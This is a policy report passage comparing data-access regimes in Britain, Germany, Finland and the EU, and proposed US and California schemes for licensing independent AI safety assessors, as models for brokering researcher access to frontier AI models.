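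The scheme follows the Five Safes, a framework that divides the risk of letting someone use confidential data into five separate questions. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions* defines each one:

| The "safe" | What it requires | Who sees to it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Every researcher has training and accreditation | UK Statistics Authority |
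| Projects | The project meets the published criteria, such as public interest, ethics and a suitable choice of data | UK Statistics Authority |
| Places | The work happens only in an accredited environment | UK Statistics Authority |
| Data | Nobody can reasonably identify a person in the records | The environment, before researchers see them |
| Outputs | Results contain nothing that could identify someone again | The environment, before results leave |

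The five questions help any broker check separately for different failures, such as an honest researcher exporting a carelessly prepared table or a well-designed project running in an insecure room. In principle, a data owner can be stricter on one point to allow more freedom on another, for example by letting more people use less detailed records. The Act leaves less room for this because it always requires the person, the project and the environment to be accredited.

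Suppose an economist in Leeds wants to study how the minimum wage affects young workers, and needs a dataset that links people's school results to their later jobs and earnings. She must first become an accredited researcher by showing that she has suitable qualifications or experience, and she may have to pass a course on handling data safely. Her accreditation is personal and isn't tied to one data environment.

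She then sends her project application to the environment where she plans to work. Its staff check the application against a standard tool, as the panel's terms of reference require (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel*). The government department that owns the data should normally have agreed by then, and it can refuse. The Authority's secretariat approves simple, low-risk projects, and panel members with the right expertise decide on the rest. The environment gives her access to the data for this project only, and checks her results before releasing them to her.

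The panel's part of the process took an average of 19 working days in 2021, when every project went through the same procedure. In 2025 the average was 1.75 working days, according to the fifth-anniversary review by the panel's chair, Paul Boyle (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel*). The secretariat approved 55 per cent of projects itself in an average of 0.63 days, while those that went to panel members took 3.1 days. The panel also shortened the forms and stopped saving applications for a monthly meeting.

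This is the best evidence from the three countries that central approval need not be slow, but it covers only a small part of the wait. Before the panel sees an application, the researcher has to write it, the environment has to check it and the data owner has to agree. Afterwards, the environment has to prepare the data. Boyle said in 2025 that the panel was still working with the environments to learn how long the whole process takes, and that it would expect them to report their turnaround times. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes quarterly average times for the full process in its own environment, including the time that researchers and data owners take.

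#### Twelve environments, unequal in size and quality

By 2025 the panel had accredited more than 6,200 researchers, more than 1,300 projects and twelve environments. The current register, the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments*, lists twelve live entries and one marked as withdrawn. Five of the twelve only prepare data, for instance by linking two sets of records and removing names. The other seven, which give researchers access, include the UK Data Archive, the SAIL Databank, ONS's Secure Research Service and a service at the University of Dundee that joined in March 2026.

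Britain has seven environments where researchers can work, but most projects seem to use the one run by ONS, and many researchers depend on it. The ONS service had 868 current projects in July 2026, 254 of which had started in the previous twelve months, according to ONS. The panel reported accrediting just over 240 projects across all the environments in the part of 2025 before its review. The periods differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide. More than 70 projects in the ONS service were using the linked school and earnings records that the economist in Leeds needs, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, a report by the programme that funds much of the country's research on government records.

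The Authority's reviews are a rare official measure of how service varies between environments. They grade each environment on security and on "capability", meaning how well the organisation handles and provides data. In the latest reviews, which date from 2024 to 2026 where the register gives a year, all twelve earned "capable" for security, so researchers get the same minimum protection everywhere. For capability, six were "maturing", five were "capable" and only the ONS service was "mature". Of the seven that researchers can use, three were "maturing".

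The Authority gave the top grade to a service run by ONS, its own executive office. The grade may well be right, as ONS has by far the most practice, but an outsider can't confirm that from the register. A single body that also accredited its competitors would face the same suspicion of favouring its own service.

The withdrawn entry is also an ONS service, the cloud-based Integrated Data Service. After building it, ONS planned to wind down the older Secure Research Service by March 2026 (ADR UK, *ONS updates transition timelines from the ONS Secure Research Service*). In July 2025 ONS instead promised to keep the older service indefinitely, and the Integrated Data Service stopped taking applications for external research (ADR UK 2025). The register does not include a reason for the withdrawal, but the closure to external research is the obvious one. The entry therefore shows little about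 how the Authority would treat an environment that had done something wrong and wanted to stay open.

Two other entries suggest that would be hard. The Authority extended the accreditation of two Scottish environments past their original end dates, one by a year and the other by 21 months, to December 2026. Both belong to the Scottish National Safe Haven, which divides its work among a supercomputing centre, a research support service and the national records office. Extensions may be routine, but closing either environment for missing a date would have disrupted research on Scottish records that depends on all three organisations.

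#### Stricter rules for the environments

The Authority proposed new criteria in 2026 and is consulting on them until 23 October. The draft (UK Statistics Authority, *Digital Economy Act 2017*) shows in unusual detail what an accreditor needs to control the bodies it approves. Environments would have to set reasonable times for preparing data, opening access and checking results, and track their performance against them. They would also have to accept audits, report actual and suspected security breaches without undue delay, and disclose past incidents, including those that led to no regulatory action.

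The draft lets the Authority suspend or withdraw accreditation, in whole or in part. The grounds include obstructing an audit, charging unlawful fees and unreasonably refusing to provide the service, so a broker could lose its accreditation for turning people away as well as for letting the wrong people in. Environments that lost accreditation could appeal only to the Authority, which would also hear appeals from refused researchers. Accreditation would normally last five years for both environments and researchers, and the Authority could tell all environments when it had suspended or removed a researcher. Access would have to be from inside the United Kingdom, and environments would have to watch for people hiding their location.

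A standard application form has taken longer to put in place than the shared legal framework. The panel was still working on the form with the environments in September 2025, including its word limits, according to its minutes of 22 September 2025 (UK Statistics Authority). The scheme may also expand. The minutes of 8 December 2025 (UK Statistics Authority) record a proposal to use the same framework, with small changes, for secure environments run by the National Health Service. The health secretary would award that accreditation, and the panel might act as its oversight board. These plans are separate from Britain's planned Health Data Research Service.

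### Germany: each centre decides for itself

Germany had research data centres before it had a body to accredit them. A commission on the links between research and official statistics recommended the centres in 2001, and the Federal Statistical Office opened one that year. In 2004 the government set up the German Data Forum (RatSWD), which accredits centres and advises on data policy. Researchers and data producers hold equal numbers of seats on it.

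About forty centres held the accreditation in the early 2020s. They include the statistical offices, the central bank and the Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households since 1984. The Institute for Employment Research in Nuremberg, part of the Federal Employment Agency, runs a centre for social-security records on jobs and wages.

To win accreditation, a centre has had to offer outside researchers at least one way to use its data, document the data well enough for strangers to understand them, and have a plan to keep them available in the long run. These basic conditions don't prescribe who should get access or how a centre should weigh a project's risks. The Forum doesn't accredit researchers or approve projects.

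Each centre does those jobs under its own law and contracts, so the rules for researchers differ between centres. Under the Federal Statistics Act, the statistical offices may open individual records for research only to universities and other institutions whose task is independent scientific research. The Socio-Economic Panel sends its standard data to researchers who sign a contract, and they analyse the files on their own computers, but it protects finer geographical details more tightly. The institute in Nuremberg has researchers work with its most detailed records in secure rooms, or send in programs and receive the results after a check.

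An economist who needs data from all three German centres must sign three sets of papers and learn three sets of rules for taking results out. Approval by one centre doesn't oblige another to accept her. This is more work than in Britain, where a researcher needs only one accreditation, which is valid everywhere. But the German centres' procedures differ partly because their data differ. Survey data whose respondents agreed to research use can be shared in ways that a complete set of wage records can't.

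The German centres have also used their freedom to do things that a uniform national rule might have prevented. The Nuremberg institute has set up secure rooms at universities abroad, including in the United States and Britain, where approved researchers log in to its servers. In this respect it has been more open to foreign researchers than the American network, which has a three-year residence rule, or than the British network would be under the draft criteria.

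The Forum monitors the centres mainly through yearly reports, in which each accredited centre supplies information on its data, services and use. The Forum then publishes an overview. Researchers who believe a centre has treated them badly can complain to the Forum, which raises the complaint with the centre. The strongest sanction is to remove accreditation, but a centre that lost it would still hold its data and could still choose who uses them.

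This makes the Forum a much weaker accreditor than the British Authority. The centres write the reports themselves, and nobody can tell from the number of users or datasets whether two centres would have given the same applicant the same answer. Some of the organisations that run accredited centres also sit on the Forum, which probably helps explain why so many centres take part willingly. It also makes the Forum unlikely to impose a standard that its members dislike.

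### Which of the three is a federation

Only the German network fits the definition of an accredited federation.

| Job | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vets the person | Census Bureau, for its centres | UK Statistics Authority | Each centre |
| Approves the project | The agency that owns the data | UK Statistics Authority, with the data owner's consent | Each centre |
| Hosts the work | 37 sites linked to the Census Bureau's servers | Seven accredited environments | Each centre, on its premises or by other routes |
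| Checks results | Census Bureau, or the agency whose data they come from | The environment | Each centre, where the data require it |
| Oversees the system | Budget office and a board of agencies, for applications | UK Statistics Authority | German Data Forum |

Britain's system is close to a single broker with enclaves run by others, although a data owner can still refuse access. It has accredited bodies, inspections and expiry dates, as a federation would, but those bodies are mostly hosts. They can raise problems with an application and check results, while the Authority approves the person and the project. The arrangement suits a country that wants one standard of vetting and more than one place to work. The panel's time fell from 19 days to under two, which suggests that the centre can avoid delays if hosts do the first check and experts handle only the difficult cases.

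The American research data centres distribute even less of the decision-making. Universities supply rooms and help with the paperwork, while federal agencies decide who gets access. Under the Standard Application Process, the sixteen agencies follow common rules but have no common decision-maker. They aren't brokers as defined in this report, because they mostly own the data they rule on. This makes them more like Anthropic or OpenAI today than an independent clearinghouse. The network does show that a country can nearly double its access points without increasing the number of bodies that approve access.

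German centres have a similar double role, since many of them belong to the organisation that collected the data. So even the German network, the only true federation of the three, is mostly a federation of data owners that each look after their own collection. It has lasted two decades under an accreditor with limited powers, which suggests that a federation can exist without a powerful regulator. But this doesn't show that such an accreditor could rescue the system if a member were careless.

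None of the three networks can settle the argument about applicant shopping either. In the United States and Germany, a researcher who is refused a particular set of records usually has nowhere else to apply for it. In Britain, the researcher could sometimes choose another environment, but the same Authority would review the application and the same department would have to consent. A dishonest applicant therefore gains nothing by applying elsewhere, and an honest applicant whom the first reviewer misjudged can only appeal. Applicant shopping would be possible in a federation of access brokers for AI models if several of them could each admit the same researcher to the same model.

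## Public permit authorities for health and platform data

Most of the bodies in the American and German networks decide on access to records that they collected themselves, whereas an access broker for frontier models would decide on access to something another organisation holds. Finland has had an authority that does this for health records since 2019, and regulators in the European Union have done it for the internal data of large online platforms since October 2025. The EU will require something similar for health data in every member state from 2029, and Britain is building its own health data service. All four systems are meant to give researchers one place to apply, but not all of them have a single body that decides.

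### Findata, the Finnish permit authority

Finland's health and social registers cover the whole population and go back decades. A study of whether diabetes leads to early retirement might need hospital records from three regions, prescriptions from the social insurance institution and work histories from the pensions centre. The Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data, which took effect in May 2019, covers the use of such records for purposes other than the one they were collected for, such as research. One of its aims was to speed up permits and spare researchers several parallel procedures, according to a Finnish health ministry memorandum on fees (Sosiaali- ja terveysministeriö, 2025).

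The Act created Findata, a permit authority attached to the national health institute. The diabetes researcher sends it one application, with a plan that names every variable she needs. Findata asks the data holders whether they can supply the records and at what cost, then grants or refuses a single permit for the whole set. The holders extract the records and send them over a secure link. Findata combines the records, replaces identity numbers with codes and puts the file in a secure enclave. The researcher works there remotely and can take out only anonymous results.

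Findata was never the only body that could approve data requests. A hospital could still decide on requests that involved only its own records, according to *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*. Statistics Finland licenses data use separately and granted 63 new licences in 2024, according to its *Granted user licences*. Findata granted 114 new permits that year, according to *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), published by Quantify Research, a company that does register studies and received five of those permits.

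Data hosting is less centralised than permitting. The ministry says that several audited enclaves are available and that researchers can pick the one whose software and computing power suit the project. By law the data go to Findata's own enclave unless the project has an important reason to use another. Many projects will have such a reason, because Findata's enclave doesn't support high-performance computing and can't combine register data with scans or genomes, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*. The university recommends CSC, a computing centre owned by the state and the universities, whose services are free for Finnish universities.

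Findata also issues the regulation that auditors use to check the other enclaves, so, like the UK Statistics Authority, it sets the standard for its competitors.

### Delay, cost and legal certainty in Finland

Findata took a median of 82 days to decide on an application in 2024, according to Quantify. More than half of its decisions only amended existing permits, which is probably quicker, so new projects may have waited longer. The University of Eastern Finland tells its researchers to expect 2 to 4 months for the decision, another 3 to 6 for the data, and 6 to 12 in total before they can start the analysis.

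The ministry estimates that Findata's own handling takes only about a quarter of the processing time for permits, and the rest goes to getting further information from data holders and applicants. For a permit that took 82 days, that would mean about 20 days of work at Findata and 60 of waiting. The holders must then extract the records, which Findata can't do for them. An access broker for frontier models would depend on developers in the same way, because only they can say whether access to, for instance, six layers of a model is feasible, and only they can set it up.

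Researchers complained about the new system early on, and the complaints continued after the start-up period. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* reports a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, in which 79 per cent found the permit process more complex than before and 55 per cent reported delayed projects. The Act was two years old at the time, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. In *Valiokunnan mietintö StVM 15/2025 vp* (2025), the health committee of the Finnish Parliament (Eduskunta) concluded from expert testimony that people had found the central model inflexible and problematic.

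Fees were another grievance. In 2026 Findata charges €1,600 for an ordinary permit, €800 for a researcher-led study without commercial funding, and €3,000 for an applicant based outside the European Economic Area. It also charges €151 for each hour spent preparing the data, and the data holders charge separately. Most of the organisations that commented on these fees wanted researcher-led studies to pay less or nothing. Yet Findata already earns far less than it spends, with about €1 million in income and about €3.6 million in spending in 2025.

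Some of the trouble came from the Act itself. Its relationship to the laws on medical research was unclear, and data collection for many large studies that follow people over decades stalled for a long time, according to the committee. Findata could not resolve this because the uncertainty was about which law applied. Parliament settled much of it by exempting consent-based clinical research from the Act starting in January 2026.

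The rules on hosting also cut Finnish researchers off from colleagues abroad. A foreign university could have its enclave audited under the Finnish rules, but none did, and the committee heard that few were likely to. Foreign researchers could log in to Finnish enclaves, but this was not enough. Findata can now let coded data go to an unaudited enclave, such as one at a well-known foreign university hospital, if the risks are minimal, the protection is adequate and somebody at a Finnish research organisation takes part. Some experts objected that Finnish enclaves must meet precise requirements while foreign ones need not. An international network of access brokers would also make it harder for researchers to work across borders if each country insisted on its own audit.

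### Finland loosens the central permit

Since 1 May 2026, applicants who need records from several public bodies can choose who decides.

| What the researcher needs | Who decided before | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Records from one public body | That body | That body, or Findata if the body has handed over its decisions |
| Records from several public bodies | Findata | Findata for all of them, or each body for its own records |
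| Records from private clinics or the national patient database | Findata | Findata |
| Statistics only, from several public bodies | Findata | Findata for all of them, or each body for its own records |

The committee heard support for both routes. Companies preferred one permit and one office to assemble the data. The wellbeing services counties, which run public health care, wanted to handle permits that cover several counties. The Finnish law firm Dittmar & Indrenius expects, in *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, that applicants could wait less because they can pick the fastest route. Applicants have had this choice for only five months, so there is little evidence to test the forecast.

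Several of the objections apply to the choice between one broker and many. The committee heard that it can be hard to judge how combining records from different holders affects privacy. A county that sees only its own part of a request would struggle to notice that the combined records would identify a patient. The reform also gives small counties work they lack the staff and expertise to do, and the government proposed €1 million to help them. Parliament's constitutional committee found the new rules on who decides what rather hard to understand, and the health committee rewrote some of them.

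The law lets a public body that can't handle its permit decisions transfer them to Findata and take them back later by giving notice. Some bodies appear to have transferred theirs already. For example, the University of Eastern Finland sends researchers to Findata for data from the Finnish Centre for Pensions and the Eastern Uusimaa county. How centralized the Finnish system is will therefore depend partly on how many public bodies want to make their own permit decisions.

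The choice of route also lets applicants shop around to a small extent. A researcher who expects one county to refuse her can add a second county's records to the request and send it to Findata, which then decides for both. This helps an honest researcher with an overcautious county just as much. In the statistical networks described in the previous section, she would usually have had nowhere else to apply.

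The reform has weakened Findata's finances. According to the ministry, Findata expects its yearly income from services to be about 30 per cent lower from 2026 on, while its costs rise, partly because of new duties under EU law. Its budget and fees together will not cover those costs. Most of a permit office's costs are fixed, so a country that keeps a central broker as one option among several must pay for it even when fewer people use it.

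Some in Finland want less centralisation, but Sitra, a public innovation fund, argues in *Fragmented health data and expertise must be unified* for a national model that would bring infrastructure, permits and research together. It sees both separate data stores and rigid permit processes as problems, so a single office that kept the old procedures would not satisfy it.

### Britain plans a single entrance

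Britain is moving in the opposite direction with its planned Health Data Research Service. Researchers who want data from different parts of the National Health Service (NHS) often have to apply to each separately. Becaris Publishing describes long delays caused by fragmented systems, inconsistent data standards and multiple approvals. The government consulted patients, clinicians and researchers between June and October 2025. According to its press release, users asked for research-ready data available through "a single front door".

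The government announced the service in April 2025, with up to £500 million of public money and £100 million from Wellcome, a charitable foundation. The UK government (2026) named Melanie Ivarsson, who had led vaccine trials at Moderna, as chief executive in January 2026. That April, a health minister told Parliament that work was under way to incorporate the service as a government company, according to *Health Data Research Service* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. The first services are due by the end of 2026, according to NHS England's *Health Data Research Service*.

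The service therefore provides an account of the problem but no results. That account comes mostly from people promoting the service, though it matches the complaints that led Finland to create Findata. Finland's experience also shows that a new central office doesn't remove the delays at the bodies that hold the data.

It isn't settled how centralised the British service will be. A single point of access can mean one body that approves every project, or one form that goes to many approvers. The American Standard Application Process works the second way, and requests that needed several approvals took more than twice as long as the rest. If local NHS bodies keep a veto, researchers will fill in fewer forms but may wait about as long. Hosting is already spread across a network of NHS secure data environments. The programme behind that network closed at the end of March 2026, according to NHS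 England (2026), as the new service was taking shape.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space, a common set of rules for using and sharing health records. Each member state must set up one or more health data access bodies, which issue permits for research and other secondary uses. A state with several must choose one to coordinate them. A country could therefore have one broker or several, and the EU as a whole will have at least 27 bodies that can issue permits.

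Researchers who need data from several countries will be able to file one application, which goes to the access body in each country. Each body decides only on the data in its own territory, so a researcher who wants hospital records from Finland, France and Spain could get two permits and a refusal.

The regulation came into force in March 2025 and applies generally from 26 March 2027, with further parts following in 2029, 2031 and 2035, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). Most of the chapter on secondary use applies from 2029. Secure enclaves will then have to meet common European requirements, which the Commission must set by March 2027. This could solve Finland's problem with foreign enclaves, since a Finnish permit could rely on an enclave in another country that meets the common requirements.

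Shared rules do not by themselves lead authorities to the same decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits the use of personal data to what is necessary. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* found that authorities in Norway, which also applies the GDPR, concentrated on how detailed the variables were, while those in France concentrated on reducing the number of people in the sample. A project that had made its variables less detailed to satisfy Norwegian reviewers might still have included too many people for French ones. Ethical approval was a separate step in Norway and part of the data application in France.

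The new regulation leaves much of this variety in place. The Finnish health ministry told the parliamentary committee that the regulation gives countries unusually wide room for national rules, and Finland planned to propose its own in autumn 2026. The EU relies mainly on cooperation to make practice more consistent. Under rules adopted by the European Union (2026), a board of national authorities will exchange best practice and should work with a "Community of Practice" of the access bodies. Health-RI's draft *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* covers how to monitor, revoke and appeal permits. These arrangements may help, but the board and the Community of Practice cannot remove an access body that repeatedly makes wrong decisions.

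### Platform data and the Irish regulator

The EU's Digital Services Act concentrates decisions far more than the health regulation does. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the two routes that Article 40 gives researchers to the data of very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to the platform for public posts and similar material. For non-public data, a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator must first vet them and their project. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections. The second route opened at the end of October 2025, after the Commission adopted a delegated act with the detailed rules.

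Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is the coordinator for 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines that the Act treats as very large, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*.

If the Irish regulator approves a researcher, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request and go to mediation. If it thinks the researcher has no right to any data at all, it may have to appeal quickly under Irish broadcasting law, according to a briefing on Mondaq. The regulator can withdraw access later if the researcher breaks the terms. An access broker with legal backing would work in roughly the same way, and it could require companies to provide access, which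 brokers for AI models currently cannot do.

#### A refused application

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own application for TikTok data in *If at first you don't succeed*. They and a colleague, all at Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok spread political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research interface failed to return, and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened.

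Ireland refused the request on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, which is the time the delegated act allows. The team had failed on five of seven points, including data security, independence from commercial interests, and its reasons for wanting so much data over such a period.

It had also failed to prove that its members were eligible researchers, even though they worked full time at universities. The documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The Dutch coordinator, which was closer to the applicants, could presumably have confirmed their jobs easily, but its assessment did not bind the Irish authority.

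Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the criticism, so their case is weak evidence that the refusal was wrong. It is better evidence of a lack of legal certainty. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot that went through the Article 40 procedure in detail, and they still misjudged it. They had written the application like a grant proposal, while the authority was preparing a legal decision that could be challenged in court. The Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants in February 2026, the same month it rejected their application. Having one decision-maker should make the rules clearer over time, because the same office makes every ruling about an Irish-based platform under the same national law, but the first applicants had no earlier rulings to consult.

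The procedure also creates a lot of work for universities. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve data protection officers, security staff and lawyers from the start, and teams from several universities need contracts that settle who is liable for a breach. Large institutions will find this easier than small ones. Centralizing the decision saves the applicant's institution little work, because the institution still has to produce most of the evidence that the central office reviews.

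#### How much depends on Ireland

The coordinators had received 49 applications in total by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most of them concerned social media. There seems to be no public count for Ireland alone, but Ireland probably has the largest share because most of the platforms are there.

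*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, reports that 116 researchers had answered its survey about their needs and plans by spring 2025. The low number may mean that researchers are waiting for clearer rules, or that the paperwork put them off. Either way, the system has not yet handled enough requests to show whether one office can cope.

Even so, the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data from a platform, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, which the Irish law firm Matheson wrote around the middle of 2026. Some months into the scheme, vetted researchers had therefore received nothing through this route from any of the 15 services under Irish supervision. Matheson knew of one reported refusal, presumably the TikTok case. Slow starts are normal for new procedures, and the regulator has good reason to prepare its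 first request carefully because a platform can contest it.

The dependence on one office would remain after the start-up problems were solved. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that national authorities have few resources and that a careless application takes up space in a long queue. If the Irish regulator lost staff, as several American statistical agencies did in 2025, the Dutch coordinator could still write opinions but couldn't approve requests for TikTok's data. The Commission enforces the platforms' duties and has already fined X, but the coordinators vet researchers.

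For the same reason, applicants gain nothing by shopping around for a regulator. A researcher can apply through the Dutch or the Irish regulator, and the same authority decides either way. If Europe copied the rule for frontier models, Marta Ruiz could file her request in Spain, but the regulator in the country where the developer has its EU base would decide on it.

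## Licensing private assessors of AI

Findata and the Irish media regulator decide on applications themselves, whereas the accreditor of a federation would have to control organisations it doesn't run. The closest examples in AI law are laws and bills that license assessors, not access brokers, so they wouldn't help Marta Ruiz get access to a frontier model. But an accreditor of brokers would need rules on many of the same points, such as what applicants must prove and when they should lose their licence.

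### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is the most detailed text. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its rules on licensed assessors apply only to "very large" developers, which over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Probably only a handful of companies meet both thresholds.

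Each of these developers would have to hire a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. The assessor would judge whether the developer's safety policies, monitoring and remedies keep catastrophic risk acceptable. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped to make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A company and its critics could agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it passes this test.

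#### Getting a licence

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write detailed rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and then issue the licences. An earlier draft from June gave the licensing job to CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Each applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

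- the benchmarks, tools and methods it will use to judge a developer
- how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how it will keep its methods up to date as models change
- which subcontractors it will use
- the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the work

The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level. Read literally, the requirement about the plan is impossible to meet, because an assessor can report weak safeguards but can't make the developer strengthen them. In practice, the under secretary would probably ask whether the applicant's methods are good enough to find serious problems.

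Expert panels, each covering one or more catastrophic risks, would advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons could say whether an applicant's tests measure anything useful, which a general official might not know. The panels would have no vote, and the bill leaves their membership to the regulations. Members may be hard to find because many of the people who understand these tests work for developers or for organisations that would apply for a licence.

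#### Access and reports

The developer would have to give its assessor timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the job. It could set only narrow security and confidentiality conditions that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The assessor would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. A developer that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. By contrast, METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent.

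This access is only for the assessment. A university lab could join as a subcontractor, but it would have to meet the same obligations as the assessor and would work on the assessor's questions. Ruiz could perhaps help test a developer's safeguards this way, but she couldn't use the arrangement to find out whether her probe works.

The assessor would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which leaves the developer less room to negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the assessor would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

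The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, though the regulations might. If the assessor concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. The government would have few ways to deal with a developer whose safeguards are poor but whose model poses no imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification and campaigns for it, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix such problems early.

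#### Losing a licence

The under secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The assessor's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The assessor departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change, such as a new source of money, compromises its independence.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its duties under the bill.
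- Models that it verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk.

An assessor could keep its licence after a model's failure if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This gives assessors a reason to report problems in writing. An accreditor of access brokers could use a similar rule. A broker would keep its accreditation after a researcher misused a model if it had spotted the danger and set sensible conditions that the researcher's university ignored.

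Losing the licence is almost the only penalty an assessor would face. The bill's fines for breaking the verification rules fall on developers. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe without clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. One argument for this immunity is that a small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity would also protect careless assessors from these lawsuits, so the scheme depends heavily on the under secretary's willingness to revoke licences. The under secretary must revoke a licence after making one of the findings, but may not look hard for grounds to do so if reluctant to lose an assessor.

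The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report to Congress every year on how many assessors hold licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out of the market and what threatens assessors' independence. This would be a stronger check than Germany has for its research data centres, where the yearly overview relies on the centres' own reports.

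#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November Trahan instead released a summary of a rewritten version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July rules on assessors may therefore change.

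If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Trahan's version has a better chance of shaping the next attempt.

### California's voluntary scheme

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how assessors can apply for official designation, what criteria they must meet, and when the agency should suspend or remove them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

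No company has to hire a designated assessor. A company might still want an audit because having had one under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from its AI.

Earlier versions offered developers much more, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have licensed private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, then added and later removed a state commission for AI standards. The resulting version commits the state to very little and gives developers little reason to take part.

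One version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final law doesn't have this condition. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, where people could also report an auditor's misconduct. Customers could use the register to identify auditors, while designation under SB 813 also means that the state has judged their competence. New York has a related bill, A11636.

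| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in the House | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Who approves assessors | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes, if they are very large | No |
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The developer |
| Payment | The rules on licensed assessors don't specify who pays | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
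| Removing an assessor | Mandatory after any of six findings | The agency writes the procedures, which must consider six kinds of failing, including lapses in cybersecurity |
| Assessor's liability | Immune except for wilful misconduct | No special protection |

The federal and state schemes could coexist. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas that include outside audits, but it probably wouldn't block SB 813, which doesn't oblige developers to do anything. An assessor might then hold two licences with different criteria. California's agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, which may limit the duplication.

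### Regulatory markets

The theory behind competing licensed assessors is older than either text. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think that governments lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves without public oversight. Their alternative works in five steps:

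1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that they are able to achieve this outcome.
3. It requires AI companies to buy the services of one of them.
4. The private regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper and better ways to reach the outcome.
5. The government checks whether they reach it and takes away the licences of those that don't.

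The FRONTIER Act follows this plan closely, except that its assessors report on developers without the power to regulate them. The theory assumes that checking an outcome is easier than working out how to achieve it. That is plausible for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes per million miles. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way, so officials would have to judge the quality of the safeguards, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

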